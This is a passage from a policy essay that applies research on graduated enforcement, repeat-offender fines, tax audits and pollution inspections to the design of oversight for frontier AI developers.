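Let *s* be the chance that an inspection of a violator finds the violation. A violator that escapes notice has the same chance of returning to the lightly watched group as a firm that really complied. The closely watched firm now complies only if

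*c* ≤ *s* × *p*₂ × (*F*₂ + *w* × *u* × *D*).

Missed violations reduce both the expected fine and the advantage that a compliant firm has in leaving the group. Cason and Gangadharan's numbers give the following results if inspections never wrongly accuse anyone:

| Violations an inspection finds | Expected fine when closely watched | Highest cost at which the firm complies | Time a constant violator spends lightly watched |
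|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 150 | About 350 | None, after its first detection |
| 50% | 75 | About 110 | 69% |
| 35% | 53 | About 70 | 81% |
| 10% | 15 | About 16 | 95% |

When inspections find only a tenth of violations, leverage almost vanishes, and a firm will pay barely more than the expected fine to comply. A firm that violates in every round spends nearly all its time in the group meant for firms with good records. It stays there for an average of 50 rounds before the authority catches it and moves it to the closely watched group, and it returns after about two and a half rounds.

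Some environmental authorities have kept their records in a similar way. Heyes (2000), in *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, warns that "compliant" is almost always the default label, so it may mean only that the agency has failed to prove a violation. In 1979 the US General Accounting Office estimated that just 3 percent of the sources labelled fully compliant with air pollution limits really were.

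An authority could require several clean inspections before it relaxes enforcement. If each inspection finds half of all violations, a violator has a 12.5 percent chance of passing three in a row. If each finds a tenth of violations, the chance is 73 percent, and only after seven inspections does it fall below 50 percent. But a developer that has started to comply must also pass all of them, and the longer this takes, the less reason it has to try. The students responded this way when returning became harder.

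Records can still help if there are enough inspections. *Harnessing enforcement leverage at the border to minimize biological risk* (Springborn, Lindsay and Epanchin-Niell, 2016) modelled US inspections of imported live plants. These inspections find only 32 to 38 percent of infested shipments. The paper compared inspecting 69 percent of all shipments with inspecting every shipment from exporters with poor records and 28 percent of those from exporters with good ones. The second policy used no more inspections but reduced the share of shipments that entered the country infested from 8.3 to 6.7 percent.

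Plant exporters send shipments month after month, so Springborn and colleagues could base each exporter's treatment on its record. A violator with a 65 percent chance of passing each inspection has only about a 1 percent chance of passing ten in a row. Frontier developers release far fewer models, and inspections of AI companies may catch a much smaller share of violations. If they catch 10 percent, a developer that always violates the rules still has a 35 percent chance of passing all ten inspections.

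The model of plant imports also suggests that leverage works best on companies that were already close to complying. Exporters for whom preventing infestation was expensive stayed in the closely watched group under both policies, so the prospect of leaving it did not change their behavior. A developer in a close race is more like these exporters than like those that can prevent infestation cheaply.

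The authority could also make each inspection more thorough. In Harrington's model, halving the number of inspections while raising the share of violations they find from 50 to 100 percent leaves the expected fine unchanged at 75. But a closely watched firm then complies at costs of up to 150, rather than about 110, because violators no longer return to the less closely watched group. Firms can also spend money on making themselves hard to inspect, according to Heyes, for instance by building clean dummy sections to show inspectors. In Heyes's model, firms do this more when inspections become more frequent and less when they become more thorough. An AI company might prepare a tidy set of test records for visitors.

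Another problem is that a company the authority never catches never enters the closely watched group. Under a rule that Lana Friesen proposed in 2003, the authority moves companies into that group at random and lets them out only after they pass an inspection. According to Springborn and colleagues, this works better than Harrington's rule unless the authority wants a very high rate of compliance. Friesen's rule suits hidden violations because close scrutiny can begin before the authority has found one. To decide which companies to release, the authority still needs inspections that can distinguish those that comply from those that carefully conceal violations.

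Inspectors can also wrongly accuse firms that comply. Harford (1991), in *Measurement error and state-dependent pollution control enforcement*, allowed for measurement errors in a two-group model and found that record-based enforcement could still cost society less than treating every firm alike. The danger is greater under Greenberg's scheme, where, as Cason and Gangadharan note, every firm eventually ends up in permanent auditing if inspectors sometimes make false accusations. For disputable violations, an authority should therefore let companies work their way out of the strictest group.

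### Should fines rise with repetition?

Most legal systems punish repeat offenders more severely, but economists have had trouble explaining why. Emons (2001), in *A Note on the Optimal Punishment for Repeat Offenders*, found that the whole fine should fall on the first offence and none on the second. In Emons's model, a person can commit the same offence twice and has a fixed amount of wealth, so a larger fine for the second offence means a smaller one for the first. The authority wants to deter both offences with the lowest possible detection probability.

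Suppose each violation earns $1 million and the violator can pay $21 million in total. Emons's conditions then give these requirements:

| First fine | Second fine | Detection probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| $21 million | Nothing | 5% |
| $10.5 million | $10.5 million | 9.5% |
| $5.25 million | $15.75 million | 19% |

A violator that offends twice pays the second fine only if it is detected both times, which has a probability of *q*². A given amount of money therefore deters more as part of the first fine. The second offence carries no fine, but the first fine is large enough to deter even someone who plans to commit both offences. Emons concedes that anyone the first fine fails to deter will always offend again. According to Emons, Burnovski and Safra found a similar result in 1994, that moving punishment from later offences to earlier ones reduces crime when detection is unlikely enough.

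Emons (2004), in *Subgame-Perfect Punishment for Repeat Offenders*, asked whether a government that wants revenue from fines would keep to such a schedule once it had caught someone. He found that it would if the gain and the harm from the offence were not too large. Otherwise, equal fines were best.

The main argument for rising fines is that a first violation may be an accident. *An Optimal Conviction Policy for Offenses* (Rubinstein, 1979) considers a taxpayer who has a known probability of leaving out some income by mistake. The authority can see the omission but not whether it was deliberate. In a single encounter, it must either punish some innocent people or encourage deliberate evasion. If the encounters repeat indefinitely, it can forgive omissions until the taxpayer's record contains clearly more of them than accidents would explain. Taxpayers then have no reason to cheat, and the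 authority punishes honest ones only a limited number of times.

The authority has to allow some margin for bad luck, or it would repeatedly punish honest taxpayers. The margin must shrink slowly as the record grows. If it never shrank, taxpayers could cheat a little forever and stay within it.

Rubinstein shows that the scheme also works when the authority discovers only some offences, but it then needs a very long record. Suppose a careful developer makes a reporting mistake in 20 percent of its releases, a careless one commits a violation in every release, and the authority discovers 5 percent of violations. It will then record violations in 1 percent of the careful developer's releases and 5 percent of the careless developer's. After 20 releases, the careless developer still has a 36 percent chance of a clean record, while the careful one has an 18 percent chance of at least one recorded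 violation. The time needed to tell careful from careless doesn't matter to Rubinstein's taxpayers, who care only about their average result over an endless future, but it does matter to a company that discounts the future.

*Escalating penalties for repeat offenders* (Emons, 2007) added accidents to the earlier model and found that fines should fall with repetition when the gain from an offence is small but rise when the gain is large. Rising fines make honesty more attractive, because an honest person who breaks a rule once by accident pays less. Chu, Hu and Huang (2000) made a related argument about wrongful convictions. If an authority wrongly fines a compliant company in 2 percent of years, the chance of this happening in two particular years is 0.04 percent, so a higher second fine rarely falls on an innocent company.

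In Polinsky and Rubinfeld's 1991 model, also in Emons's survey, the authority cannot see how much an offender gains illicitly, but a second offence after a fine is evidence that the gain is large. This applies well to AI, since outsiders can only guess what a week's head start is worth. If a developer pays a $1 million fine and then skips the same test for its next model, the authority has good reason to think the fine was too small.

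These arguments justify a lower fine for accidents more than they justify a low maximum for every first violation. Since the state penalties are only maximums, a court could still impose a small fine for an honest mistake if the maximum were $3 million from the first violation. With a 5 percent chance of detection, that higher maximum would raise the cost of lifelong violation from $0.83 million to $1.5 million and triple the expected fine for starting. Even reversing New York's order, to $3 million for the first violation and $1 million for each later one, would raise the lifelong cost to $1.17 million.

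### How well the models fit AI developers

Emons's assumption of fixed wealth fits frontier developers badly. A company with $20 billion in revenue can pay both of New York's fines many times over, so a higher first fine would not reduce what it could pay later. There is then no reason to let the second violation go unfined, though there is still reason to fine the first heavily. Harford likewise found that an authority should probably set the fines in both groups at the maximum and distinguish between companies by other means.

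Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, points out that Harrington's result depends on firms being identical and the authority knowing their compliance costs. AI developers differ a good deal, and what they gain by breaking a rule can change within weeks when a rival announces a new model. Inspection rates set for an ordinary year might deter nobody during a race. A race also raises the effective discount rate, because a company that fears falling behind for good cares less about supervision three years from now.

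Record-based inspection was also meant to save effort for authorities that watch thousands of firms. An authority with only a handful of frontier developers to watch could keep all of them in the closely watched group if it had enough qualified staff. It would then avoid treating companies more lightly because of unreliable clean records, but it could no longer offer lighter treatment as a reward.

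An authority that oversees several duties at the same company has another way to bargain. *Regulatory dealing*, which offers another explanation for Harrington's puzzle, models an agency that tolerates violations in some areas to obtain more compliance in others. An AI regulator might overlook a late report if the developer ran a test the law did not require. This works only if the regulator can confirm that the developer ran the test, so it is better suited to duties with visible results.

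### Reviewing past conduct after the first detection

An authority that has caught a developer once can look for earlier violations instead of waiting for new ones. Suppose that whenever it catches the developer, it also examines the two previous years, finds every violation in them and penalises each one separately. The third penalty then comes after 22 years on average instead of 60, and keeps 28 percent of its weight instead of 3.7 percent. The 28 percent is slightly more than the penalty keeps under the tenfold increase in later scrutiny.

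If a developer had been violating the rules for at least three years, the first detection would bring three penalties at once. If a court applied New York's higher maximum to two of them, the total would be $7 million instead of $1 million. The present value of the penalties for lifelong violation would be about $3.2 million, compared with $0.83 million under rising fines without a review. Even if each penalty were only $1 million, the present value would be $1.3 million.

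Experimental evidence supports this. Cason and Gangadharan describe a 1993 experiment in which Alm and colleagues compared audits of past years with audits of future years after a first detection. People complied less when the extra audits covered only future years, because they could cheat until they were caught and then report honestly while the authority was watching. When the extra audits covered past years, people could not undo their earlier cheating.

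A review mainly deters habitual violations. The developer that gains $100,000 a year faces an expected fine of $50,000 in the first year, so it violates. In the second year, detection would expose both violations and bring fines of up to $4 million. The expected fine is then $200,000, so the developer complies. By the fourth year the first violation is too old for the review, and violating is profitable again. The developer would break the rule one year in three instead of every year, until the authority caught it. Extending the review to five or ten years would make violations rarer, but it would not deter the first one.

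Reviews of past conduct also depend on the evidence surviving. Cason and Gangadharan consider such reviews impractical for much environmental regulation, because nobody can go back and measure last year's emissions. Reviews are more practical for AI development, since test results, code changes and internal messages leave dated records. But the documents that the state laws require developers to keep would not show that a test had been omitted. Only the underlying logs would show that, and a company that expects a review has a reason to delete them. An authority that wanted to rely on reviews would need a rule requiring developers to preserve those logs, with a penalty for missing records as high as the penalty for the violations they might have revealed.

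## What tax audits show about those who can hide

Tax authorities also depend on records that people may falsify or destroy, and they have better measurements of how much people hide than most regulators do. Ordinary audits reveal little about taxpayers as a whole because authorities usually pick returns that look suspicious, so some authorities also audit a random sample. If auditors find hidden income on 8 percent of randomly chosen returns, then about 8 percent of all returns probably contain hidden income that an auditor could find.

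Researchers can also compare the people in such a sample with similar people whom the authority did not audit, or have the authority send audit warnings at random and see who pays more. It helps that a tax return reports a sum of money, because an auditor's correction then shows how much the taxpayer left out.

### Income that somebody else reports

In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011), Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues studied more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the other half. The next year it sent audit threats to randomly chosen people in both halves. People hid almost none of the income that an employer or bank had reported to the authority, but they hid a substantial share of the income that only they reported. The audits and threats raised self-reported income but had no effect on income reported by others.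 The audits found little evasion overall because other parties report most Danish income.

American estimates follow the same pattern. Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues (2025), in *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution*, cite these figures from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority:

| Main types of income | What the IRS learns from others | Share that people fail to report |
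|---|---|---|
| Wages and salaries | Substantial information, and the employer withholds the tax | 1% |
| Interest and dividends | Substantial information | 7% |
| Partnership income, capital gains | Some information | 19% |
| Self-employment, farm and rental income | Little or none | 63% |

The bottom 99 percent of Americans get about 90 percent of their income from wages and pensions, and most of the rest from self-employment. At the rates in the table, they would hide about 7 percent of their income (0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 63%). An authority that looked only at this average would think its taxpayers fairly honest, and would miss that nearly nine-tenths of the hidden money came from self-employment.

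Fines can't explain these differences, because they are broadly the same for hidden wages and hidden business income. But people who want to hide income may choose to work for themselves, which would explain part of the gap.

*No Taxation without Information* (Pomeranz 2015) is less open to that objection because it compares different kinds of transactions. It reports two randomised experiments with more than 400,000 Chilean firms that pay value-added tax. Suppose one firm sells another $1,000 of goods at a tax rate of 19 percent. The seller could save $190 by hiding the sale, but the buyer can deduct that $190 from its own tax bill, so it wants the sale recorded. VoxDev, a development economics website, explains that the two firms have opposite interests in reporting the same transaction. A household that buys the goods can't deduct the tax, so it doesn't have that reason to insist on a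 receipt.

The Chilean tax authority's announcement of extra monitoring had less effect on transactions with a paper trail than on those without one, apparently because the trail had already deterred much of the evasion. Enforcement against a firm also made its suppliers more compliant, perhaps because a firm that expects scrutiny wants proper invoices for everything it buys.

These studies show that people facing similar penalties behave very differently depending on what the authority can learn about them from someone else. They do not show that fines are useless. A paper trail without any penalty would probably deter few people, and the studies did not compare small fines with very large ones.

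### An audit threat in Minnesota

In January 1995, the Minnesota Department of Revenue sent 1,724 randomly chosen taxpayers a letter saying it would closely examine the returns they were about to file, and might also review earlier years if it found irregularities. The department's report, *The Minnesota Income Tax Compliance Experiment* (Coleman 1996), compared the change in these taxpayers' taxes since the previous year with the change for people who received no letter.

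| Group | Average effect of the letter on state tax paid |
|---|---|
| Low and middle income, lower risk | +$36 |
| Low and middle income, higher risk | +$186 |
| Income over $100,000 | −$288, with a standard error of $2,482 |

The higher-risk group had business or farm income and paid estimated tax during the year, which suggests that employers had not withheld all their tax. Their payments rose by almost 10 percent. As in Denmark, the threat had the most effect on people with more opportunity to hide income.

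The richest group's taxes varied so much from year to year that the average is almost meaningless. Coleman also used a test that extreme cases don't distort, and it showed a modest fall in reported income and tax. Some rich taxpayers did become more forthcoming, as 21 percent of those who got the letter declared certain additions to their income, compared with 13 percent of the control group. Coleman called the reaction mixed and said that the department could not put a dollar figure on the fall. *Taxpayer response to an increased probability of audit* (Christian, Slemrod and Blumenthal, 2001) analysed the same experiment and reported that the high-income group's reported tax "fell sharply", though the evidence that it fell is stronger than the evidence of how much.

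*The Determinants of Income Tax Compliance* (Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod, 1998) suggests that rich taxpayers who declare less after learning that an audit is certain may be treating the audit as a negotiation. Suppose an auditor thinks someone owes $120,000 and the two sides usually settle halfway between their figures. If the taxpayer declares $80,000, they settle at $100,000, but if the taxpayer declares $60,000, they settle at $90,000. A very low figure is normally risky because it may attract an audit, but someone who is certain to be audited has less reason to avoid declaring one.

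Negotiation is possible only if the right answer is unclear, as it often is in AI safety. A developer that expects officials to examine its safety framework might first propose weak safeguards, then offer the ones it had planned all along as concessions. This would be harder for an authority to address than a late report, because a weak first draft breaks no rule.

The Minnesota experiment also tested gentler methods. The department offered 3,448 people extra help with their taxes, but only 14 percent called, and the offer had no net effect on what the group paid. A letter explaining that most people pay honestly had a modest positive effect, but a letter describing the public services that taxes fund did not. These results give the trust position limited support and suggest that a friendlier authority does not automatically get more honest returns.

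### Do firms calculate the odds?

The deterrence condition assumes that a company knows its chance of detection and responds when that chance changes. *Tax Audits as Scarecrows* (Bergolo, Ceni and colleagues, 2019) tested this with Uruguay's tax authority, which sent letters to 20,440 small and medium-sized firms. The researchers surveyed the firms about what they thought of the audit process and used official records to see how much tax they paid.

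Information about audits made firms pay more, but not in the way Allingham and Sandmo's model of evasion predicts. The researchers, who compared audits to scarecrows, thought that the letters frightened firms and that frightened people give little weight to probabilities. Similarly, in the church-tax experiment in Bavaria, threatening to audit 50 percent of people worked no better than threatening to audit 10 percent.

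If AI developers reacted this way, a regulator could get a good deal of compliance from a few visible inspections, even if it were unlikely to detect any given violation. But the Uruguayan firms were small or medium-sized, and their owners may have had nobody to estimate the risk for them. A frontier developer can have its lawyers find out how many inspectors the authority employs, and it has much more at stake if the estimate is wrong.

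### After the auditors leave

In laboratory experiments by Guala and Mittone, people tended to evade more right after an audit. Researchers call this the "bomb crater" effect, after soldiers who hid in fresh craters because they thought a second shell was unlikely to hit the same place. This reasoning is wrong if audits are random. If the chance of an audit is 10 percent each year, the chance of being audited both this year and next is 1 percent, but someone who has already been audited this year still has a 10 percent chance of being audited next year. DeBacker, Heim and colleagues cite these experiments in their 2013 presentation *The Impact of Legal Enforcement* and also mention misperception as a possible cause.

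Large organisations may do something similar for better reasons. *Legal Enforcement and Corporate Behavior* (DeBacker, Heim and colleagues, 2015) used IRS data and financial statements to follow American corporations after an audit. The corporations gradually became more aggressive about reducing their taxes for a few years, then sharply less so. One explanation is that corporations expect a few years without another audit and take advantage of them until the next one seems due.

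The other explanation is that corporations keep revising their estimate of the audit risk. Imagine a corporation that thinks its yearly chance of an audit is equally likely to be 50 or 10 percent, which gives an estimate of 30 percent. An audit raises the estimate to 43 percent. After one year without another audit it falls to 39 percent, then to 34 and 28 percent in the next two years. The corporation grows bolder as its estimate falls, without making any error about probability. The findings fit both explanations, and an authority could respond to either by making its audits less predictable. It could also review past years, so that violations in years without an audit could still be caught.

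Individuals have responded better. Advani, Elming and Shaw (2023), in *The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits*, used random audits of more than 53,000 British tax returns and found that an audit raised the tax people reported for five years. The increase came entirely from people whose returns had contained errors. Those whose returns the auditors found correct did not change their reporting, which is some reassurance that checking honest people doesn't make them less honest.

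The effect lasted longer for stable kinds of income. Once an auditor discovers that someone earns $12,000 a year from renting out a flat, the tax authority will probably notice if the rent is missing from the next return. Last year's freelance earnings are a much weaker guide to this year's. DeBacker, Heim and colleagues (2018), in *Once Bitten, Twice Shy?*, found much the same in random American audits from 2006 to 2009. People with volatile incomes soon went back to their old behaviour, and the effect was short-lived where nobody else reported the income to the authority. Audits also had less effect on sophisticated taxpayers.

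Frontier AI changes quickly, so it is closer to freelance income than to rent. An inspector who learns in detail how a developer tested one model may know little about the next, which could have new abilities and need different tests. The lasting benefit of an inspection may therefore come from learning about things that change slowly, such as who approves a release and where the company keeps its logs.

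People can also learn from an audit that their evasion is unlikely to be detected. In a laboratory experiment, Kasper and Alm's *Audits, Audit Effectiveness, and Post-audit Tax Compliance* varied the share of undeclared income that audits detected. Participants became more compliant after effective audits and less compliant after ineffective ones. The relatively compliant participants reacted most strongly, which is hard to reconcile with the British result, though they may still have had some undeclared income for an audit to find.

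When an audit misses hidden income, the taxpayer has reason to lower their estimate of how often auditors find it. Suppose an AI developer thinks it equally likely that inspectors find 80 percent or 20 percent of omitted tests, so it puts the chance of being caught for omitting one at 50 percent. If inspectors find the test it omitted, that estimate rises to 68 percent. If they miss it, the estimate falls to 32 percent, and the expected penalty for omitting the next test falls by more than a third. The firms in Uruguay feared audits they had only read about, so a new authority may deter some violations before it inspects anyone. If it then hurries through many shallow inspections, it could end up with less deterrent power than it started with.

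### What random audits missed at the top

IRS random audits for the tax years 2006 to 2013 covered 105,167 people, including 12,003 in the top 1 percent by reported income. Across most of the income distribution, auditors found that people had not reported 4 to 5 percent of their true income. In the top 0.01 percent, they found only 0.6 percent unreported.

Guyton and colleagues had several reasons to disbelieve the random audits, which implied that the top 0.01 percent evaded less than 0.05 percent of the tax they owed. The IRS also audited about 17 percent of this group each year in its ordinary, targeted work, and those auditors recommended an average of $967 million a year in extra tax. Even if nobody else in the group had evaded anything, the group would have evaded at least 1.2 percent of the tax it owed. Random selection finds violations that nobody suspected, but only if the auditors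 recognise them, and some of the targeted audits were done by specialists in the affairs of the very rich.

The researchers had a rare chance to check how often auditors missed hidden foreign bank accounts. In 2008 the US government began taking legal action against foreign banks, which handed over records of Americans' concealed accounts. From 2009 it also let people disclose such accounts and pay penalties without facing criminal prosecution. Guyton and colleagues looked for people who came forward after a random audit. Auditors had checked whether 98 of these people had properly declared their foreign accounts, and had caught fewer than five.

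An audit therefore had at most about a 4 percent chance of finding such an account. If the audits of 17 percent of the top group were no better, the yearly chance of detection would have been about 0.7 percent (0.17 × 0.04). The sample is small and would leave out people caught by an earlier audit. But almost 7 percent of the top 0.01 percent were on the researchers' lists of likely offshore evaders, far more than the random audits suggested.

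Private businesses caused a larger gap. Many rich Americans own partnerships or similar firms whose profits are taxable on the owners' personal returns. In the random audits, the IRS examined the owners but rarely the firms, and found that owners had left out about 5 percent of this income. When it audited a random sample of 4,515 such firms for 2003 and 2004, it found that they had left out about 20 percent.

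The firms do send the IRS a form stating each owner's share of the profits. Unlike an employer's report of wages, this form may come from a firm that the owner controls. Similarly, when an AI developer publishes results from an outside evaluator, the evaluator may not be much of a check if the developer pays it and it sees only what the developer shows it.

Guyton and colleagues estimated how much the audits had missed under three sets of assumptions:

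| | Random audits alone | Low estimate | Main estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of its income that the top 1% hides | 2.3% | 5.6% | 9.2% | 14.9% |
| Top 1%'s share of all hidden income | 11.4% | 20.7% | 33.0% | 44.2% |

The wide range shows how uncertain the correction is. Some of the arrangements are also legally doubtful, and the researchers generally followed the auditors' view of what counted as evasion. Under all three estimates, however, the top 1 percent no longer appear honest.

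The IRS had long known that its auditors missed some hidden income. Its standard correction is to estimate the chance that an auditor detects hidden income, partly from differences in how much auditors find, and then calculate what they would have found if they had missed nothing. This helps when one auditor overlooks income that another would have caught, but it is much less reliable for income in a foreign account that almost no auditor had the means to find.

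### Why the rich pay to hide

To explain these results, Guyton and colleagues added one option to Allingham and Sandmo's model. A taxpayer can pay a fixed cost, such as a lawyer's fee for setting up a shell company, to reduce the chance of detection. Let *k* be that cost, *E* the income hidden, and *θ* what the taxpayer loses per hidden dollar if caught. If concealment reduces the detection probability from *p* to *p*′, a risk-neutral evader pays for it when

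(*p* − *p*′) × *θ* × *E* > *k*.

Suppose the shell company costs $50,000 and cuts the chance of detection by 90 percent, and being caught costs 50 cents per hidden dollar. If the chance of detection was 20 percent without it, the shell company pays for itself once someone hides about $560,000. If the chance was only 2 percent, they would have to hide about $5.6 million. Hiding is therefore most attractive to people who have a lot to hide and whom the authority watches closely, as is true of the rich in the United States.

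The same would apply to a frontier developer under close supervision. Higher fines and more frequent inspections can both encourage concealment, as in the earlier examples, so the authority does better to get its information from a source the company does not control. The United States did this in its campaign against foreign accounts by pursuing the banks. About 56,000 people and businesses then joined the disclosure programme, though some may have come forward for other reasons.

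### What an audit is worth

The IRS spends an average of $6,418 on a face-to-face audit and $564 on one by letter, according to Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025). Examining a rich person's businesses takes even more time. But *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues, 2025) found that an extra dollar spent auditing people in the top 10 percent by income brought in more than $12, compared with $5 for people in the bottom half.

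Most of this money comes after the audit. Hendren and Sprung-Keyser (2025), who coauthored the study, put the initial return at $2.17 per dollar on average and about $3.20 for people just below the top 0.1 percent. The study used random audits and found that people's later tax payments bring in at least three times as much as the audit itself. Advani and colleagues found a smaller effect in Britain, where 60 to 65 percent of the revenue came from later reporting, about one and a half to two times what the audit recovered directly.

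If inspections of AI developers worked similarly, a legislature that judged them by the fines they produced would see only a small part of their benefit. The comparison is loose because a fine for hiding a test result does not recover a debt, and nobody can add up the value of the tests that developers ran because they expected an inspector. An authority that issues few fines may still struggle to defend its budget.

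Cheaper measures can be as cost-effective as an audit. Kotsadam, Løyland and colleagues (2024) studied people who had claimed large tax deductions and were randomly assigned either an audit by letter or a request to look at their deductions again. Both reduced the deductions people claimed that year and the next. The audit cost about five times as much as the request and had about five times the effect. This supports starting at the bottom of the enforcement pyramid, at least where people may have made honest mistakes or can easily correct a doubtful claim.

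Audits of complicated ownership structures are more expensive but may return more per dollar. Guyton and colleagues cite an estimate that audits of simple partnerships bring in $10 for every dollar spent, while audits of partnerships with several layers of ownership bring in $20. Despite these returns, the IRS audited only about 0.05 percent of partnerships and similar firms in 2019, down more than 80 percent since 2011 amid budget cuts.

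### From millions of taxpayers to a few developers

The finding most likely to hold for AI is that independent records matter. A company that rents out computing power knows roughly how much a developer used, and an outside evaluator knows which results it gave the developer. If both reported this directly to the authority, a developer that left something out of its own report would have to worry about a mismatch, as a Danish employee would. The third party's incentives would also matter. A Chilean buyer has money to lose if the seller hides a sale, but a cloud company may have more to lose by annoying one of its largest customers.

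AI regulation lacks much of what made the tax studies possible. Minnesota's researchers calculated that they needed about 1,600 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5 percent rise in tax payments. There are perhaps five or ten frontier developers, so an authority could audit all of them and still not know whether the audits or something else, such as a new chief executive, had changed their behaviour.

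Tax auditors also have a sum to look for, while an inspector who thinks a developer's filters are too weak often has no figure to check. Disputes over complex partnerships can still last for years and strain the IRS's resources, even though the IRS has far more experience with partnerships than any authority has with AI safeguards. A tax authority that wins can still collect the unpaid tax and a penalty, but an AI regulator that wins after two years cannot undo any harm the model did in the meantime.

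An AI authority could still use random selection inside each company. A company may run thousands of tests on a model, and an inspector could pick 50 at random from its computer logs and check whether it had reported the results properly. If the company had misreported 5 percent of its tests, the inspector would have a 92 percent chance of picking at least one of them (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). If it had hidden a single alarming result among 1,000, the chance would be only 5 percent, and the inspector would do better to look first at the tests for the most dangerous abilities. In both cases the logs must list every test, because the inspector would miss any test run on computers they didn't know about, just as the IRS's random audits missed Swiss bank accounts.

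## What inspections of companies show

A large company can adapt to being watched in ways that few individual taxpayers can, such as learning the inspectors' habits, preparing for their visits and designing a product to pass a test. The best evidence on inspections of companies comes from studies of air pollution, where researchers can sometimes measure a company's emissions without relying on its own reports.

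### Rising penalties at American factories

*Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) is the most direct test of graduated enforcement. It studies the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The EPA and state agencies class each plant as compliant, a regular violator or a "high priority violator". Serious or repeated violations put a plant in the high priority category, and it can leave only after fixing every outstanding violation.

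In 2011, for example, someone at a Texas oil refinery closed a valve that should have stayed open, and the resulting leak made the refinery a high priority violator. The next year, a small release similar to earlier ones brought double the usual fine. The refinery returned to normal treatment in 2013, after making two investments in pollution control.

The 2019 draft of the study covers about 108,000 plants from 2007 to 2013:

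| Per plant and quarter | Compliant | Regular violator | High priority violator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an inspection | 8.5% | 23.4% | 39.6% |
| Chance of a fine | 0.15% | 2.75% | 11.9% |
| Average fine, counting plants that paid nothing | $40 | $610 | $8,050 |

High priority violators might pay more simply because they pollute more, so these averages can't show whether escalation works. To test this, Blundell and colleagues modeled a plant's decisions. They first used the records to estimate how likely the authorities were to inspect, fine or reclassify a plant with a given history. They assumed that managers know these odds and that a violator decides each quarter whether to invest in pollution control, weighing the cost against the penalties it would avoid. They then found the investment costs at which the model's plants invested about as often as real ones, and reran the model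 with different fines.

In the version of the model where all plants have the same costs, an investment is as burdensome as a $480,000 fine. Being a high priority violator is as burdensome as a fine of $10,900 a quarter, on top of the actual fines and inspections. That is more than the average fine that comes with the label, and the two together come to about $19,000 a quarter. At the model's discount rate of 5 percent a year, the total burden on a plant that never fixed its violations would have a present value of about $1.5 million, three times the burden of the investment.

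Without escalation, pollution damage would be 164 percent higher if the authorities collected the same total in fines. To keep damage at its actual level, they would have to collect 519 percent more. These results come from a model in which plants differ in their costs. In the draft's version, where all plants had the same costs, removing escalation raised damage by only about 21 percent. Plants that find compliance expensive keep violating under a moderate flat fine, but escalation eventually makes the penalty high enough that many of them comply, and the authorities don't need to know in advance which plants these are.

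Making fines rise more steeply would add little, since doubling them for high priority violators would reduce pollution damage by about 3 percent. But fines for these plants were already 13 times those for regular violators on average, while New York's and Illinois's maximum fines for AI developers only triple. The EPA also considers how much a plant gained from its violation when it sets a fine, which the state AI laws do not require.

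This is good evidence that escalation can work when an authority knows who is violating. It is weak evidence about hidden violations, because in the model the plant and the authority learn of a violation at the same time. Blundell and colleagues also treated plants' reports about themselves as accurate and counted plants of unknown status as compliant. Most of those plants had unknown status because they had not been inspected on time. The simulations tested higher fines and the burden of the label, but they kept the inspection rules fixed and so did not test closer inspection. EPA inspectors can also measure a smokestack's emissions and compare them with a numerical limit, but AI safeguards often have no such limit.

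The EPA's rule for leaving the top category is still useful for AI. In Harrington's model, a violator could return to lighter supervision by passing an inspection that missed its violation. The EPA instead requires a plant to resolve the known problem. An AI authority could likewise keep a developer under close supervision until the developer installed the missing safeguard and showed that it worked, even if it passed inspections in the meantime.

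### Twice as many inspections in Gujarat

If rising fines work only after detection, an obvious remedy is to inspect more often. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) tested this with an environmental regulator in India. The sample was 960 industrial plants in Gujarat, according to J-PAL's summary of the same title. The regulator doubled its inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of plants and assigned the extra visits at random.

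Plants in this group were more than twice as likely as the others to be cited for breaking pollution standards, but they complied only slightly more. Duflo and colleagues estimated from 10,000 interactions between plants and the regulator that costly penalties fell mainly on extreme polluters. A plant that was moderately over the limit could therefore be cited again with little risk of a costly penalty. This supports Ayres and Braithwaite's view that a mild first step needs the threat of harsher penalties behind it.

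The extra visits also went to the wrong plants. When the regulator chose where to go, it inspected half the plants less than once a year and those it expected to be dirtiest up to ten times. In simulations, inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, although Duflo and colleagues found that the regulator had poor information about pollution.

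A regulator with poor information can still choose plants to inspect much better than random selection would. Suppose 10 of 100 plants are extreme polluters and the regulator can visit 20. Random visits would reach two extreme polluters on average. If three in ten of the plants the regulator suspects are extreme polluters, visiting 20 suspected plants would reach six on average.

A new AI authority has no record of violations to help it choose which of a developer's tests and models to examine. Random checks would help it build one, even if they found little at first. The Gujarat result is a reason not to judge such an authority by how many visits it makes or warnings it issues.

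### Cleaner air on monitored days

Inspections also reveal less if companies know when they will happen. Many American air-quality monitors operate only one day in six, on a schedule that the EPA used to publish a year ahead. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used daily satellite measurements of particles in the air to compare monitored and unmonitored days at 1,193 sites from 2001 to 2013.

Air pollution was 1.6 percent higher on unmonitored days, a gap about as large as the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. Zou's checks suggest that deliberate behaviour caused the gap. No gap appeared around sites that monitored the air every day, or around monitors for pollutants with no legal limit. At 490 monitoring sites that closed, the gap disappeared afterwards because pollution rose on the days that would have been monitored.

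The average gap is small because most places had no reason to cheat most of the time. The gap was more than 7 percent after a month in which pollution had exceeded the annual limit of 15 micrograms per cubic metre, and almost zero after a month of clean air. If pollution at ground level followed the satellite measure, a 7 percent gap would make a true average of 15 look like about 14.2, enough to bring a county under the limit.

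Local governments may have helped arrange this, since a county that breaks the limit faces costly restrictions. Cities were 10 percent more likely on monitored days to issue pollution warnings, which ask residents to drive less and save energy. The extra warnings made up only about 100 of 6,232, so they can't explain the whole gap. Large gaps were also more common in counties with many wood product manufacturers, which often have spare capacity and can shift production between days.

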